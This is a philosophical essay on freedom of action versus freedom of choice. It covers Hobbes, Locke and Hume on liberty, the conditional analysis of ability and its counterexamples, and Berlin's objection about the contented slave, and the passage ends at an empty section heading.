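# Freedom of action and freedom of choice: what makes an action an agent's own

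## What freedom of action and freedom of choice are

An agent, meaning anything that acts, has freedom of action when nothing stops it from doing what it wills, and freedom of choice when it is free in forming that will. Most philosophers call freedom of choice "freedom of the will" or simply "free will". Seebass, in *Freedom Without Choice?*, derives both kinds of freedom from the general idea that to be free is to be unhindered, since a person can be hindered either in acting as she wills or in forming that will. The modern debate descends largely from Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and David Hume.

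### Allison and her dog

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* explains the difference between freedom of action and freedom of choice with the example of Allison, who is deciding whether to walk her dog. It is cold and she would rather stay in, but the dog needs exercise, and she decides that on balance she should take him. On an ordinary day, she then walks him.

Suppose instead that she makes this decision just after a nap, during which a blizzard piled snow against her front door. She has chosen freely, but she lacks freedom of action because she cannot get out. Or suppose that the weather is fine, but someone brainwashed her during the nap into wanting to walk the dog. She does what she wants and nothing stops her, but she lacks freedom of choice because someone else caused her desire. If both the blizzard and the brainwashing happen, she has neither freedom.

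| | Nothing stops her from doing what she wills | Something stops her |
|---|---|---|
| **She is free in forming her will** | Both freedoms: she weighs the cold against the dog's needs, decides to go and goes. | Freedom of choice without freedom of action: she decides to go, unaware that snow has blocked the door. |
| **She is not free in forming her will** | Freedom of action without freedom of choice: brainwashing gives her a compulsive desire to walk the dog, and she walks him. | Neither freedom: the same compulsive desire drives her to a door that will not open. |

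The snow leaves Allison's will as free as it was before because she does not know about it. As Harry Frankfurt points out in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Watson's 1982 collection *Free Will*), people who know that they cannot do something adjust their desires, which narrows the range of choices they can make. Had Allison looked out of the window, she might have decided to dig, or to go back to sleep.

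The brainwashed walk is the contested case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that it is a free action, presumably because the decision behind it does not arise from Allison's free will, and infers that free action seems to require free will. The table is still correct if we distinguish "freedom of action" from "free action". An agent has freedom of action if nothing blocks it from doing what it wills. Calling something a free action usually means also approving of where the will came from. Frankfurt uses the narrower notion when he observes that an animal may be free to run in whatever direction it wants, although nobody supposes that animals have free will. Allison's dog has freedom of action in this sense when it is let off the leash in a field.

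Psychological disorders supply more familiar cases than brainwashing, though some fit the table better than others. A. J. Ayer, in another essay in Watson's collection, describes a kleptomaniac who would steal no matter what he resolved to do. The kleptomaniac plainly lacks freedom of choice. It is less clear that he has freedom of action, because Hobbes's free agent can "forbear as he will" as well as do as he will, and a kleptomaniac who resolved not to steal would fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) gives a cleaner case in Luke, who has a severe fear of open spaces. His door is unlocked and he would go outside if he chose to, but his fear makes him unable to choose to.

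Some philosophers would reject the table. Hume defined liberty as the power to act or not act according to what the will determines, and thought that everyone has it who is not a prisoner in chains. On his account, there is no further freedom for the two rows to record. René Descartes, by contrast, held that the will is by nature so free that nothing can ever constrain it, which would leave the bottom row empty. An older text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will*, which reports his view, adds that most philosophers disagree and find it easy to conceive of a will that is not free. They have in mind people like Luke and the brainwashed Allison.

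### The terms

An action is something an agent does, rather than something that happens in or to it. Allison's arm goes up when she reaches for the leash. It might also go up if somebody tickled her in her sleep, but then she would not have acted. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the common answer in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries was a desire or act of will that caused the movement. Many later philosophers answered that it is an intention. Others doubt that an action can be divided into a movement and something extra.

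An end, or goal, is what an agent is trying to bring about. In an example from the same entry, a man called Larry goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut. The haircut is his end and the trip is his means to it. Gus may also sell cream soda, which Larry likes, but if that is not why he went, the soda was not his end in going, even if he enjoys it there. Not everything an agent causes is an end, either. In an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, a person flips a switch to turn on the light, which also alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is something the person did but was not trying to do.

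An agent's will is the desire or intention that moves it to act, or would move it if nothing interfered. People also have many desires that never move them to act. If someone wants both to go running and to stay in a warm bed, and she gets up and runs, the desire to run was her will. The words "would move it" cover cases like that of the snowed-in Allison, who has a will to walk the dog even though she can't.

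Intention is harder to define, but it is roughly a commitment to an outcome or course of action that guides what an agent does. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that desires cannot provide this commitment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with a visit to the dentist. Someone can want clean teeth for months, and know that she needs a dentist to get them, but she sets off only once she intends to go. Her intention settles the matter, which her desire had left open. Frankfurt notes that a stronger conflicting desire can still override an intention. If a guest firmly intends to skip dessert but eats it anyway, her will, in the sense just given, was to eat.

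Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If it is true, a complete description of the universe 100 million years ago, together with the laws, entails that Allison walks her dog this afternoon. This would hold even though nobody has such a description or could use it to predict the walk. Compatibilism is the view that freedom and determinism can both be real, so that Allison's decision might be free even though its causes reach back before there were any people. Incompatibilists deny that both can be real.

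Determinism threatens freedom of choice more than freedom of action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent could do what she wants even if prior causes determined her to do it, so it is fairly easy to be a compatibilist about freedom of action. The hard dispute is about the will. Immanuel Kant, Thomas Reid and later critics of compatibilism replied that it is not enough that Allison would have stayed at home if she had willed to, because she must also have been able to will it.

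### Why philosophers separate them

The usual reason for the distinction is responsibility. Whether people achieve their ends depends partly on things wholly beyond their control, and the world also limits what they can sensibly attempt. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy text concludes that, since people are not usually answerable for those conditions, it is plausible that they are answerable chiefly for their choices. Suppose Allison's dog misses his walk on two afternoons. On the first, she decided to take him but snow stopped her. On the second, the path was clear and she could not be bothered. The dog is equally badly off both times, but Allison is to blame only for the second.

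This is a good argument for distinguishing the two freedoms, but a weaker one for thinking that choices are up to the agent in a way that outcomes are not. Watson's introduction to his collection lists phobias, addictions, neurosis and brainwashing as constraints that are less conspicuous than locked doors, and all of them act on the will. Ayer extended the worry to people with nothing wrong with them. Suppose that a person's choices come from her character, and that she formed her character by strength of will. We can then ask how her will came to have that strength. If it was an accident, it is odd to give her credit for it. If it was not, something caused it, and we are back to determinism. Ayer thought that a caused choice may still be free if the cause does not constrain the agent, because he contrasted freedom with constraint rather than causation. Forming an end seems to depend on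 the agent more than achieving it does, but his question shows that this appearance needs a defence.

Even a philosopher who thinks the appearance is mistaken can use the distinction to separate hindrances to action from hindrances to choice. A shovel would restore the snowed-in Allison's freedom of action, but it would not help Luke.

### "Freedom of choice" in political philosophy

Political philosophers often use "freedom of choice" in a different sense, to mean having options open. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1958) distinguished negative freedom, roughly which doors, or options, are open to a person, from positive freedom, which is being master of one's own life. In a lecture handout, *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, Pettit (2009) quotes Berlin's fuller statement that the extent of negative freedom depends on which doors are open, how many there are, how far they stand open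 and what lies beyond them. In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference*, Pettit (2011) presents Hobbes and Berlin as disagreeing about what "freedom of choice" requires. He uses the phrase to mean access to options, whatever the origin of the agent's preferences.

The political notion is less confusingly called open options, meaning courses of action that an agent could carry out if it tried, whether or not it wants them. A person can have freedom of choice in one sense and lack it in the other. Snowed-in Allison formed her will freely, so she has freedom of choice in the sense of free will, but the option she chose is closed. Brainwashed Allison's will is not free, yet she has plenty of open options, since she could stay at home or visit a neighbour if she tried.

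Berlin's positive freedom comes closer to freedom of the will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes an agent whom nobody stops but who fails to control a passion he would rather be rid of. He is free in the sense that no one is stopping him, but not in the sense of self-determination. Positive freedom is still much broader than freedom of the will, because it includes controlling one's destiny in one's own interests.

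### Questions that follow

Defining freedom of action as being able to do what one wills raises the question of whether freedom should be measured by what one wills. Suppose that snow has blocked Allison's garage but not her front door, and that she wanted to take a walk and never thought of driving. On Hobbes's view, as Pettit reads him, she has lost no freedom, because the option she prefers is still open. On Berlin's view she is less free, because she has lost an option, whether or not she wanted it. Intuitions support both views. Seebass observes that having 80 television programmes instead of 2 does not make him forty times freer if he does not care about the other 78.

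The brainwashed walk raises a different problem, which is what makes an action the agent's own. Unlike someone whose arm goes up in sleep, Allison was moved by a desire, and she may have chosen the route and remembered the leash. Yet we may be inclined to credit the walk to whoever brainwashed her, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict regards his craving as a force other than himself. The missing relation between agent and action is called ownership. Being moved by a desire in one's own head does not seem to be enough for it.

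It is also not obvious which things have ends. A river without dams flows freely, in Seebass's general sense of being unhindered, but it is not trying to reach the sea. Fire acts on the log it burns, but not in the way that ants act when building a nest or a cat when stalking a bird. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels of action, from involuntary behaviour through goal-directed activity, such as a spider's, to intentional action and the autonomous acts of self-conscious agents. Where an animal or machine falls on that scale determines which questions about its freedom make sense. A thing that wills nothing can neither have nor lack freedom of action, since there is nothing it wills that an obstacle could prevent.

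## Freedom of action as being able to do what one wills

Hobbes, Locke and Hume all defined freedom as, roughly, being able to do what one wills. Their definitions look alike, but they have different implications for whether a man is free when he happily stays in a room he could not have left, or when he is too ill to get out of bed.

### Three definitions

In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, chapter 21 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defines liberty as the absence of opposition, meaning "external impediments of motion", and applies this first to physical bodies. Water lacks liberty when banks stop it from spreading, as does an animal behind a wall. A free man is one who "is not hindered to do what he has a will to" in those things that his strength and wit enable him to do, so the question of someone's freedom arises only for things he is able to do. Hobbes also thought that liberty and necessity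 are compatible. Water running down a channel is at liberty because nothing blocks it, yet it runs there of necessity. Likewise, people act freely when they do what they will, although their wills have causes that reach back to God.

In *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), Locke defines liberty as "a power in any agent to do or forbear any particular action", depending on which of the two the agent's mind prefers. Water and tennis balls are not free by this definition, whether moving or still, because they do not think and so cannot prefer motion to rest. Someone with a will can also lack freedom. A man who falls into the water when a bridge breaks under him would prefer not to fall, but he is not free because his preference makes no difference. Nor is someone whose arm strikes a friend in a convulsion. Falls and convulsions are not ordinarily considered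 things people do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* explains that Locke most likely counted any motion of the body or operation of the mind as an action.

In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume defined liberty as the power to act or not act as the will determines. If we choose to stay at rest, we may, and if we choose to move, we also may. He called this "hypothetical liberty", presumably because of its conditional form, and thought that nobody who understood the definition would deny that people have it. He thought "liberty" could otherwise mean only the absence of necessity, which he equated with chance, and he held that chance does not exist.

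### The locked room

Leisinger, in *Liberty and Suspension in Locke's Essay*, sets out the usual reading of Locke's definition as a test with two conditions. An agent S is free with respect to an act if and only if:

1. S is able to do it if S wills to do it, and
2. S is able not to do it if S wills not to do it.

Leisinger reads the conditions as causal, so whether S acts must depend on what S wills. Willing also differs from wanting. Locke remarks that a man might prefer flying to walking, but that nobody would say he ever wills to fly. In the first edition of the *Essay*, Locke treated willing as being more pleased with one thing than another. From the second edition on, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated it as a command that the mind gives to the body or to itself, and that it can give only for things it believes to be in its power.

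Locke's best-known example shows why the test has two conditions. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room where there is a person he longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes up, is delighted with the company, and stays to talk, not knowing that he is locked in. He can stay if he wills to, but he cannot leave if he wills to, so he is not free with respect to staying. Locke says that the man is not at liberty to go, but thinks nobody will doubt that he stays voluntarily.

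For Locke, staying voluntarily means staying because one wills to. Some commentators have objected that the man's will cannot be what keeps him in the room, since the locked door would have kept him there anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that his staying can have two causes, his will and the lock. One could go further and doubt that the lock has any effect while he sits talking, since he never tries the door. Either way, his will seems to explain his staying at least as well as the lock does.

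Locke says much the same about a paralysed man who sits still and prefers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke On Freedom* suggests that this man, like the one in the room, does not know about his condition. If he did, it would be as hard to see how he could will to sit still as how anyone could will not to jump over their house. An act can also be free without being voluntary. Suppose a father lets his four-year-old daughter lift his arm for fun. He did not will the arm to rise, but he could have lifted it himself or kept it down, so he meets both of Locke's conditions for freedom.

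Suppose we drop half of Locke's test and require only that the agent be able to do what he actually wills. The man in the room wills to stay and is able to, so he is free on this one-way test. He is not free on Locke's two-way test, which also requires that he be able to leave if he willed to.

Hobbes's definition of a free man is naturally read as making the man in the room free, since nothing hinders him from doing what he has a will to do. Hobbes likewise thought that a closed tennis court was no impediment to a man with no will to play. But at the opening of *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes writes that whatever is shut into a certain space "hath not liberty to go further", without adding that it must want to go further. This implies that the man in the room has lost some liberty whatever he wants.

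Hume gave two accounts of liberty that conflict in some cases. Russell, in *Hume's Lengthy Digression*, points out that the liberty Hume defended in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) was "liberty of spontaneity", which is acting on one's own will and desires without external obstacles. Someone who chooses to stay in a room has this liberty even if the door is locked. She does not have the hypothetical liberty of the *Enquiry*, because she could not leave if she chose to. Hume believed in both kinds of liberty and does not seem to have worried about cases where someone has one but not the other.

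Each test suits a different purpose. The one-way test is the right one for judging whether anything thwarted the man in the room, and nothing did. We need the two-way test to judge what was up to him, because whether he spent the evening there was not, however much he enjoyed it. It is less clear which test matters for blame. Suppose he had promised to meet a friend elsewhere that evening, remembered the promise, and decided he would rather stay. The friend could reasonably be annoyed with him for that decision, even though the man could not have kept the appointment if he had tried.

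### "Could have done otherwise"

The two-way test implies that an agent who acts freely could have done something else. Determinism seems to conflict with this, because if the past and the laws of nature fixed what someone did, it is natural to think that he could not have done anything else.

One well-known reply is that "could" hides an "if". Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, attributes the reply to the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards and to many philosophers of the twentieth century, most notably G. E. Moore. It consists in claiming that two statements mean the same:

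- (a) He could have done otherwise.
- (b) If he had chosen to do otherwise, he would have done otherwise.

According to the conditional analysis, "he could have acted otherwise" means "he would have acted otherwise if he had chosen to." Suppose that a murderer's beliefs and desires, together with what he saw, caused him to fire a gun. It may still be true that he would not have fired if he had chosen not to. That conditional is consistent with determinism, so if the analysis is correct, the claim that he could have acted otherwise is consistent with determinism too.

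Moore defended the analysis by appealing to ordinary speech. We constantly distinguish between things that did not happen but could have and things that could not have happened. Moore could have walked a mile in twenty minutes one morning, though he didn't, but he could not have run two miles in five minutes. Even if everything has a cause, the two feats still differ, and a plausible account of the difference is that he would have walked the mile if he had chosen to, but would not have run the two miles whatever he chose. The analysis also explains what is wrong with fatalism, the idea that the same thing will happen whatever we choose. Determinism does not imply fatalism, because our choices are among the causes of what happens. Moore was more cautious about free will than his critics sometimes suggest. He said he could not be certain that (b) was not all we mean by it, and he left open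 that "could" has another sense in which determinism would rule out doing otherwise.

Locke's test resembles the conditional analysis, but it requires that an agent be *able* to act if she wills to, whereas (b) requires only that she *would* act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone whose arm is chained down, with a friend standing by who would break the chains and lift the arm as soon as she willed it to rise. Her arm would rise if she willed it to, but she is not free to raise it, because the power to do so belongs to her friend.

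### Three counterexamples

J. L. Austin gave one of the first influential objections to the conditional analysis in his lecture "Ifs and Cans" (1956). A golfer misses a very short putt and is annoyed with himself because he could have holed it. On the conditional analysis, this should mean that he would have holed it if he had tried. But he did try, and he missed. So it seems that someone can have the ability to do a thing even on an occasion when he tries and fails.

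A defender could reply that the golfer would have holed the putt if the conditions had been slightly different, or that he holes most putts like it. Austin anticipated the first reply and insisted that he meant the conditions precisely as they were. The second is more promising, since no golfer's skill is infallible. But a good record on similar putts is evidence of a general skill, and it is not obvious how that shows he could have holed this one. The example shows that (b) is too demanding as an account of ability, but not what a less demanding account would be.

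Chisholm objected that (b) also demands too little. Suppose that the murderer could not have chosen to hold his fire. Then it makes no difference that he would have held it if he had so chosen. To get from (b) to (a), he argued, we need a further premise:

- (c) He could have chosen to do otherwise.

Analysing (c) in the same way as (a) would not help. We would get "if he had chosen to choose otherwise, he would have chosen otherwise", and would then have to ask whether he could have made that earlier choice. Luke, who cannot choose to go out because he fears open spaces, is an example of what Chisholm had in mind.

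The objection refutes the claim that (a) and (b) mean the same, but it is not enough to support Chisholm's further conclusion that responsibility conflicts with determinism. He compared a weak-willed man who gives in to a flood of desire with a dam that gives way to a flood of water, and held that neither could have done anything else. A compatibilist can accept that some people are unable to choose otherwise and deny that everyone whose choices have causes is like them. Something is plainly wrong with Luke, and we would need a separate argument to show that the rest of us are in his position just because our decisions also have causes.

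In "Cans without Ifs" (1968), Keith Lehrer described a man with a pathological aversion to the small red sugar balls in a bowl of sweets in front of him, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would, since nothing would physically stop him. But he cannot bring himself to choose to, and so he can't take one. Lehrer's case has the same structure as Chisholm's, but it is harder for a compatibilist to reject. A compatibilist may refuse to suppose that an ordinary murderer could not have chosen otherwise, because that is what determinists and their opponents dispute. It is much easier to agree that someone with a severe enough aversion can't take a sweet, whatever we think about determinism.

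Leisinger applies a similar case to Locke. A kleptomaniac steals a necklace because of a compulsion she cannot resist. Ayer's kleptomaniac would steal even if he resolved not to, but Leisinger's would leave the necklace alone if she willed to. Her compulsion determines what she wills. She meets both of Locke's conditions, so she is free on the usual reading of Locke. Leisinger rejects that reading and argues that Locke also required a person's will to depend on her own judgement about what is good. He quotes a passage in which Locke says that we would not be free if anything else determined our wills. If Leisinger is right, Locke's liberty includes some freedom of choice as well as freedom of action.

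### Abilities as dispositions

More recent compatibilists have tried to repair the conditional analysis by comparing abilities with dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives fragility and solubility as examples of dispositions. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and determinism gives us no reason to doubt this. If the ability to do something is also a disposition, perhaps people can have abilities they never use, whether or not determinism is true.

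Philosophers once analysed dispositions with a simple conditional as well, so that "this glass is fragile" meant "this glass would break if something struck it". Schrenk (2010), in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*, credits C. B. Martin's paper "Dispositions and Conditionals" (1994) with ending this approach. Martin showed that such a conditional is neither sufficient nor necessary for having the disposition. He imagined a dead wire connected to a device, called a "fink", that makes the wire live as soon as a conductor touches it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, but the wire is not live. With an "antidote", the disposition is present but the conditional is false. A poison is still poisonous even if it does no harm to someone who has also swallowed something that counteracts it.

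The counterexamples to the conditional analysis of ability are similar. The woman in chains with a helpful friend resembles the dead wire, because in both cases the conditional is true only because something else would intervene. Austin's golfer is more like the poison, since he has the ability but it does not produce its usual result. Philosophers concluded from Martin's examples that dispositions are more complicated than the simple conditional allows, and nobody concluded that there are no dispositions or that determinism is incompatible with them. Kadri Vihvelin, in "Free Will Demystified" (2004), and Michael Fara, in "Masked Abilities and Compatibilism" (2008), drew a similar conclusion about abilities.

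In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) use the name "new dispositionalists" for philosophers who hold that an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she has a disposition to do it when she tries, or when something else properly motivates her. Fara emphasised that something can block an ability without removing it, as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. Vihvelin adapted a more elaborate conditional that David Lewis had devised for dispositions. Roughly, an agent can do something if she has internal properties such that, if she chose to do it and kept those properties for long enough, they and her choice would together cause her to do it. The requirement that she keep the properties excludes cases in which the choice itself would give her a power she lacked, as when touching a dead wire makes it live.

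The repair deals quite well with the golfer, who may have a disposition to hole short putts that does not operate every time. It less obviously solves the case of Lehrer's man. His arm works, and if he tried to take a red sweet he would get one, so he seems to have the disposition and should count as able to take it. Vetter and Jaster argue that the new dispositionalism shares some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Vihvelin can reply that choosing is also an ability. She holds that the ability to make choices for reasons is a bundle of dispositions, such as the dispositions to deliberate and to revise one's beliefs, and Lehrer's man might lack one of these where red sweets are concerned. This seems a better answer than analysing (c) with another "if he had chosen". But it needs an independent account of when someone has the disposition to choose a thing, and it moves the difficulty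 from freedom of action to freedom of choice.

The man in the locked room raises a different difficulty. He is still disposed to walk out of a room when he tries, even though the door is locked, just as a pianist keeps her skill when she has no piano. If abilities are dispositions of this kind, he has the ability to leave and lacks only the opportunity. That is a reasonable way to talk, but it means that a theory of abilities could be at most one part of a theory of freedom of action, because Locke's test also requires opportunity.

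Incompatibilists can press a version of this point. In a 2009 paper on the new dispositionalism, Randolph Clarke accepted that one kind of capacity to act consists in having a disposition, but argued that this leaves the main disputes about free will unresolved. Suppose that Allison stays at home one afternoon because she can't be bothered to walk the dog. An incompatibilist can agree that she still had the capacity to walk him, just as a sleeping pianist still has the capacity to play. The incompatibilist's question is whether she could have used that capacity that afternoon, given everything that had already happened. The comparison with dispositions doesn't answer this question, since we can agree that a glass on a shelf is fragile without having any view about whether it could have broken that day, given the actual past and laws of nature.

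Vetter (2019) argues in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that the new dispositionalism fails as a general account of abilities, whatever its merits in the debate about free will, and notes that incompatibilists tend to reject the approach altogether. Most philosophers now regard the simple conditional analysis as refuted. Matthew Mandelkern and two colleagues defended a more sophisticated conditional account of ability in 2017, but others have replied that the conditional analysis should not be revived. No successor has won general agreement, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to explain "able" in terms that determinists and their opponents both accept. Locke's two conditions can still be used, because they take the notion of being able for granted, and we can usually tell whether a door is locked without a theory of ability.

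### Obstacles, threats and lack of power

An obstacle, such as a locked door, blocks something the agent could otherwise do. An agent may also lack the power to do it in the first place, because of paralysis or not knowing how. A threat, unlike either, leaves the agent able to act but attaches a penalty to doing so.

Hobbes counts only external obstacles as a loss of liberty. He writes in *Of the Liberty of Subjects* that when something in a thing's own constitution stops it from moving, we say it lacks the power to move, not the liberty. His examples are a stone lying still and a man whose illness keeps him in bed. Locke disagrees, holding that a man lacks freedom whether palsy or the stocks prevent his legs from obeying his mind. He also distinguishes restraint, which stops someone from doing what he wills, from compulsion, which makes him do or go on doing something against his will. He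 counts a man whose legs jerk in an uncontrollable dance as under compulsion, even though no other person is forcing him to move.

It is harder to tell whether Hume thought illness, as well as obstacles, could take away liberty. By his definition, a paralysed man lacks liberty because he cannot move if he chooses to. But the only people Hume excludes are prisoners in chains, which suggests that he was thinking only of obstacles. He may have forgotten about illness. The remark about prisoners matters little to his argument that liberty is compatible with necessity.

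Hobbes's distinction between lacking freedom and lacking power has some merit. We would not usually say that a man with a broken leg is not free to go for a walk, and describing him and a prisoner in the same terms would be misleading if we wanted to know who was to blame. But the distinction is difficult to apply. Suppose that someone drugs a man so that he can't stand up. The impediment is in his body, so he seems to lack only power, although another person has confined him as effectively as with a chain. Locke's test avoids this difficulty because it depends on what the man is able to do, not on where the impediment is.

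Hobbes holds that threats do not take away liberty, because "fear and liberty are consistent". A man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that his ship will sink does so willingly, and could refuse. A man who pays a debt only because he is afraid of prison was likewise at liberty to keep the money. Hobbes similarly calls laws "artificial chains", which hold "by the danger, though not by the difficulty of breaking them", so in the strict sense people are free to break any law that they are able to break. He also uses a looser sense, in which the liberty of a subject covers only what the law does not regulate. He notes that an Englishman was once at liberty to retake his own land by force and that a statute later removed this liberty, though it left him as strong as before.

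The debtor is also free by Locke's test, since he can pay if he wills to and can refrain if he wills not to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that Locke used threats to show that will and desire can conflict. Someone who is threatened into arguing for a cause may will to persuade his listener while hoping to fail, but he still does what he wills. According to Locke, however, a man on the rack is not at liberty to put the pain out of his mind, and a violent passion can carry our thoughts away as a hurricane carries our bodies. So a threat that caused enough terror could presumably remove some freedom of thought, even if the person could still refuse to comply.

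In the *Enquiry*, Hume treats the prospect of legal punishment as one motive among others, though he does not discuss threats directly. His definition of liberty only requires that we can act or not act as our will determines, so someone who obeys the law out of fear has liberty. Another person's settled will can, however, be an obstacle in the same sense as a wall. Hume describes a prisoner who gives up on his gaoler and works on the walls instead, because stone and iron seem more likely to yield.

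| | Hobbes | Locke | Hume, in the *Enquiry* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A locked door, and the agent wills to leave** | Not free | Not free | Not free |
| **A locked door, and the agent wills to stay** | Free, by his definition of a free man | Not free | Not free |
| **Paralysis or illness** | Lacks power, not liberty | Not free | Not free by his definition, though he mentions only prisoners |
| **A threat** | Free | Free, unless terror overwhelms the mind | Free, by implication |

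To many people, a threat seems to make someone less free. Locke's test may seem to miss this partly because we have been applying it to the wrong act. The debtor can keep his money, and he can stay out of prison, but he can't do both even if he wills to. So he fails Locke's test for the combined act of keeping his money and staying out of prison. A threat does close an option, provided that we describe the option in enough detail.

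This does not explain everything that people find objectionable about threats. The storm leaves the sailor unable to keep both his goods and his ship, as a pirate would by offering to spare the ship in exchange for the cargo. Most of us would say the pirate had taken away the sailor's freedom, but we might hesitate to say so of the storm. Hobbes, Locke and Hume cannot distinguish the two cases by their definitions, which mention only what an agent wills and what it can do.

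## Whether freedom should be measured against what the agent actually wants

Suppose this time that a neighbour's car is blocking Allison's garage, but she has no thought of driving. Hobbes and Berlin disagree about whether this makes her less free. Hobbes's answer is that she loses no freedom. This fits the view that Pettit calls nonfrustration, on which an agent is free if the option it prefers is open, so an obstacle takes away freedom only if it blocks an end that the agent actually has. Berlin's answer, that she loses some freedom, fits noninterference, the view that an agent is free only if every option is open, whether or not the agent wants it.

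The obstacle here is a car rather than snow because Berlin, like most of the political philosophers in this dispute, counts only obstacles that other people create as limits on freedom. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they would call someone trapped by a snowdrift unable to leave, but not unfree to leave. On this view, the pirate takes away the sailor's freedom, but the storm does not.

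### The tennis court

In the 1650s, Hobbes and John Bramhall, an Anglican bishop, argued at length in print about liberty and necessity. Bramhall thought Hobbes had contradicted himself by defining liberty as the absence of external impediments and a free agent as someone who has not finished deliberating. A man deliberating about whether to play tennis while the door of the tennis court is locked would be free by the second definition but not by the first. If he decided not to play because he felt unwell or did not want to risk his money, he would no longer be free by the second definition, even though nothing external stood in his way.

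Hobbes replied that "it is no impediment to him that the door is shut" until the man has a will to play, and that he has no such will until he finishes deliberating. Hobbes took "impediment" to mean "an opposition to endeavour", so a shut door does not impede a man who is not endeavouring to play. Pettit uses this reply to show how far Hobbes was from Berlin.

Bramhall also made a more serious charge against Hobbes. Hobbes believed that whenever someone does not do a thing, external causes have made it necessary that he not do it. Bramhall asked whether those causes were also external impediments, in which case nobody is ever free to do anything except what he actually does. Hobbes answered that causes which take away a man's wish to play do not oppose his endeavour, because they leave him with no endeavour to oppose.

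This is a good answer to Bramhall's charge, but it does not depend on what Hobbes said about the door. We could define an impediment as anything that would stop a man if he tried. A dislike of tennis is not an impediment in this sense, because it keeps him from trying but would not stop him if he did. The locked door is an impediment whether he tries or not. Hobbes could then have agreed with Bramhall about the tennis court and still held that liberty is compatible with necessity.

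Hobbes's version also implies, oddly, that the man loses some liberty by making up his mind, although nothing about the court has changed. The locked door does not impede him while he deliberates, but it does as soon as he decides to play. Hobbes may not have minded this, since he claims in *Leviathan* that deliberation gets its name from putting an end to our liberty.

### The prisoner and the free man

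The main argument for measuring freedom against an agent's ends is that a rival measure, the bare capacity to will, is inadequate. A prisoner who does not know that his door is locked can will to leave, and so can a man in an unlocked room. Rogers Albritton even argued that nothing of this kind limits the will at all. If the two men have the same capacity to will, that capacity doesn't explain how their situations differ. They differ because something blocks the prisoner from doing what he wills. The argument concludes that we should measure freedom by whether obstacles stand between an agent and its ends.

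The argument works against the view that freedom is only the ability to will. It does not show that wants matter, because noninterference also distinguishes the two men, only one of whom is behind a locked door. The argument can also be turned against nonfrustration. If neither man wants to leave, nothing frustrates either of them, so their situations are the same by the standard of nonfrustration, even though one of them is still in prison.

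A better reason for considering wants is that everyone faces an enormous number of obstacles. Allison cannot enter most of the buildings in her town, and this does not bother her. Unless we consider what people care about, it is hard to explain why a locked bank vault matters less to her freedom than being locked out of her own home. But this justifies only giving some obstacles more weight than others, not ignoring every obstacle that an agent has no present wish to get past.

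### The contented slave

Berlin objected that if only the options a person wants count toward his freedom, he can become free by ceasing to want whatever is closed to him. In a sentence that Pettit quotes, he wrote, "I need only contract or extinguish my wishes and I am made free." On this view, a slave who wants only what his master allows would be perfectly free, and a prisoner could become free by coming to like his cell.

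The Stoics and ascetics recommended that people stop wanting what they cannot get. Berlin compared this to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. Hiruta (2014), in *The Meaning and Value of Freedom*, explains the objection by distinguishing between being free and feeling free. A novelist who is struggling with a book can end his frustration by getting it published or by giving up his ambition to write, but Berlin regarded the second as a version of sour grapes.

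Berlin had made the same mistake. His 1958 lecture defined liberty as the absence of obstacles to people's desires. In his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he admitted the error and said that liberty depends on which doors are open, not on whether anyone wants to go through them. He noted that, under the old definition, a ruler could liberate people by conditioning them to lose any desires the ruler had decided not to satisfy. The error is a little surprising, since the original lecture already used this objection against the Stoics. The correction was also incomplete. The later text of the lecture still defines oppression by the part that other people play in "frustrating my wishes", though it also condemns blocking "every door but one", however good the remaining door may be.

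A supporter of nonfrustration could accept that people can become freer by desiring less, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to John Macmurray. But then it should not matter how they came to desire less, so even brainwashing could make them freer, which few people would accept.

A more attractive view counts the wants the slave would have had if every door had been open. On this view, he is still unfree if he wants to stay only because he has given up hope of leaving. This seems right, but it abandons the idea that his actual wants are what matter, and it still counts as free a slave who would have wanted to stay anyway. Another reply is that the slave's contentment might not last, and that he is unfree because his master would stop him if he changed his mind, but this is just what supporters of noninterference say.

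Given Berlin's objection, I do not think nonfrustration is a good measure of how free someone's situation is. It may still be right about a single act, since nothing thwarts the slave in staying where he is, or the man in Locke's locked room. But the objection shows that most people who want to be free want much more than to act without being thwarted.

However, it is difficult to remove desires from the definition entirely. Hiruta notes that Berlin, unlike Hobbes, thought a credible threat of death could take away someone's liberty. The libertarian philosopher Hillel Steiner disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a threat makes an option less desirable but not impossible, so anyone who counts threats as obstacles is again appealing to the agent's desires. One solution is to count combinations of actions, as with Hobbes's debtor, because a threat makes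 some combinations impossible whatever the agent wants.

### Three doors

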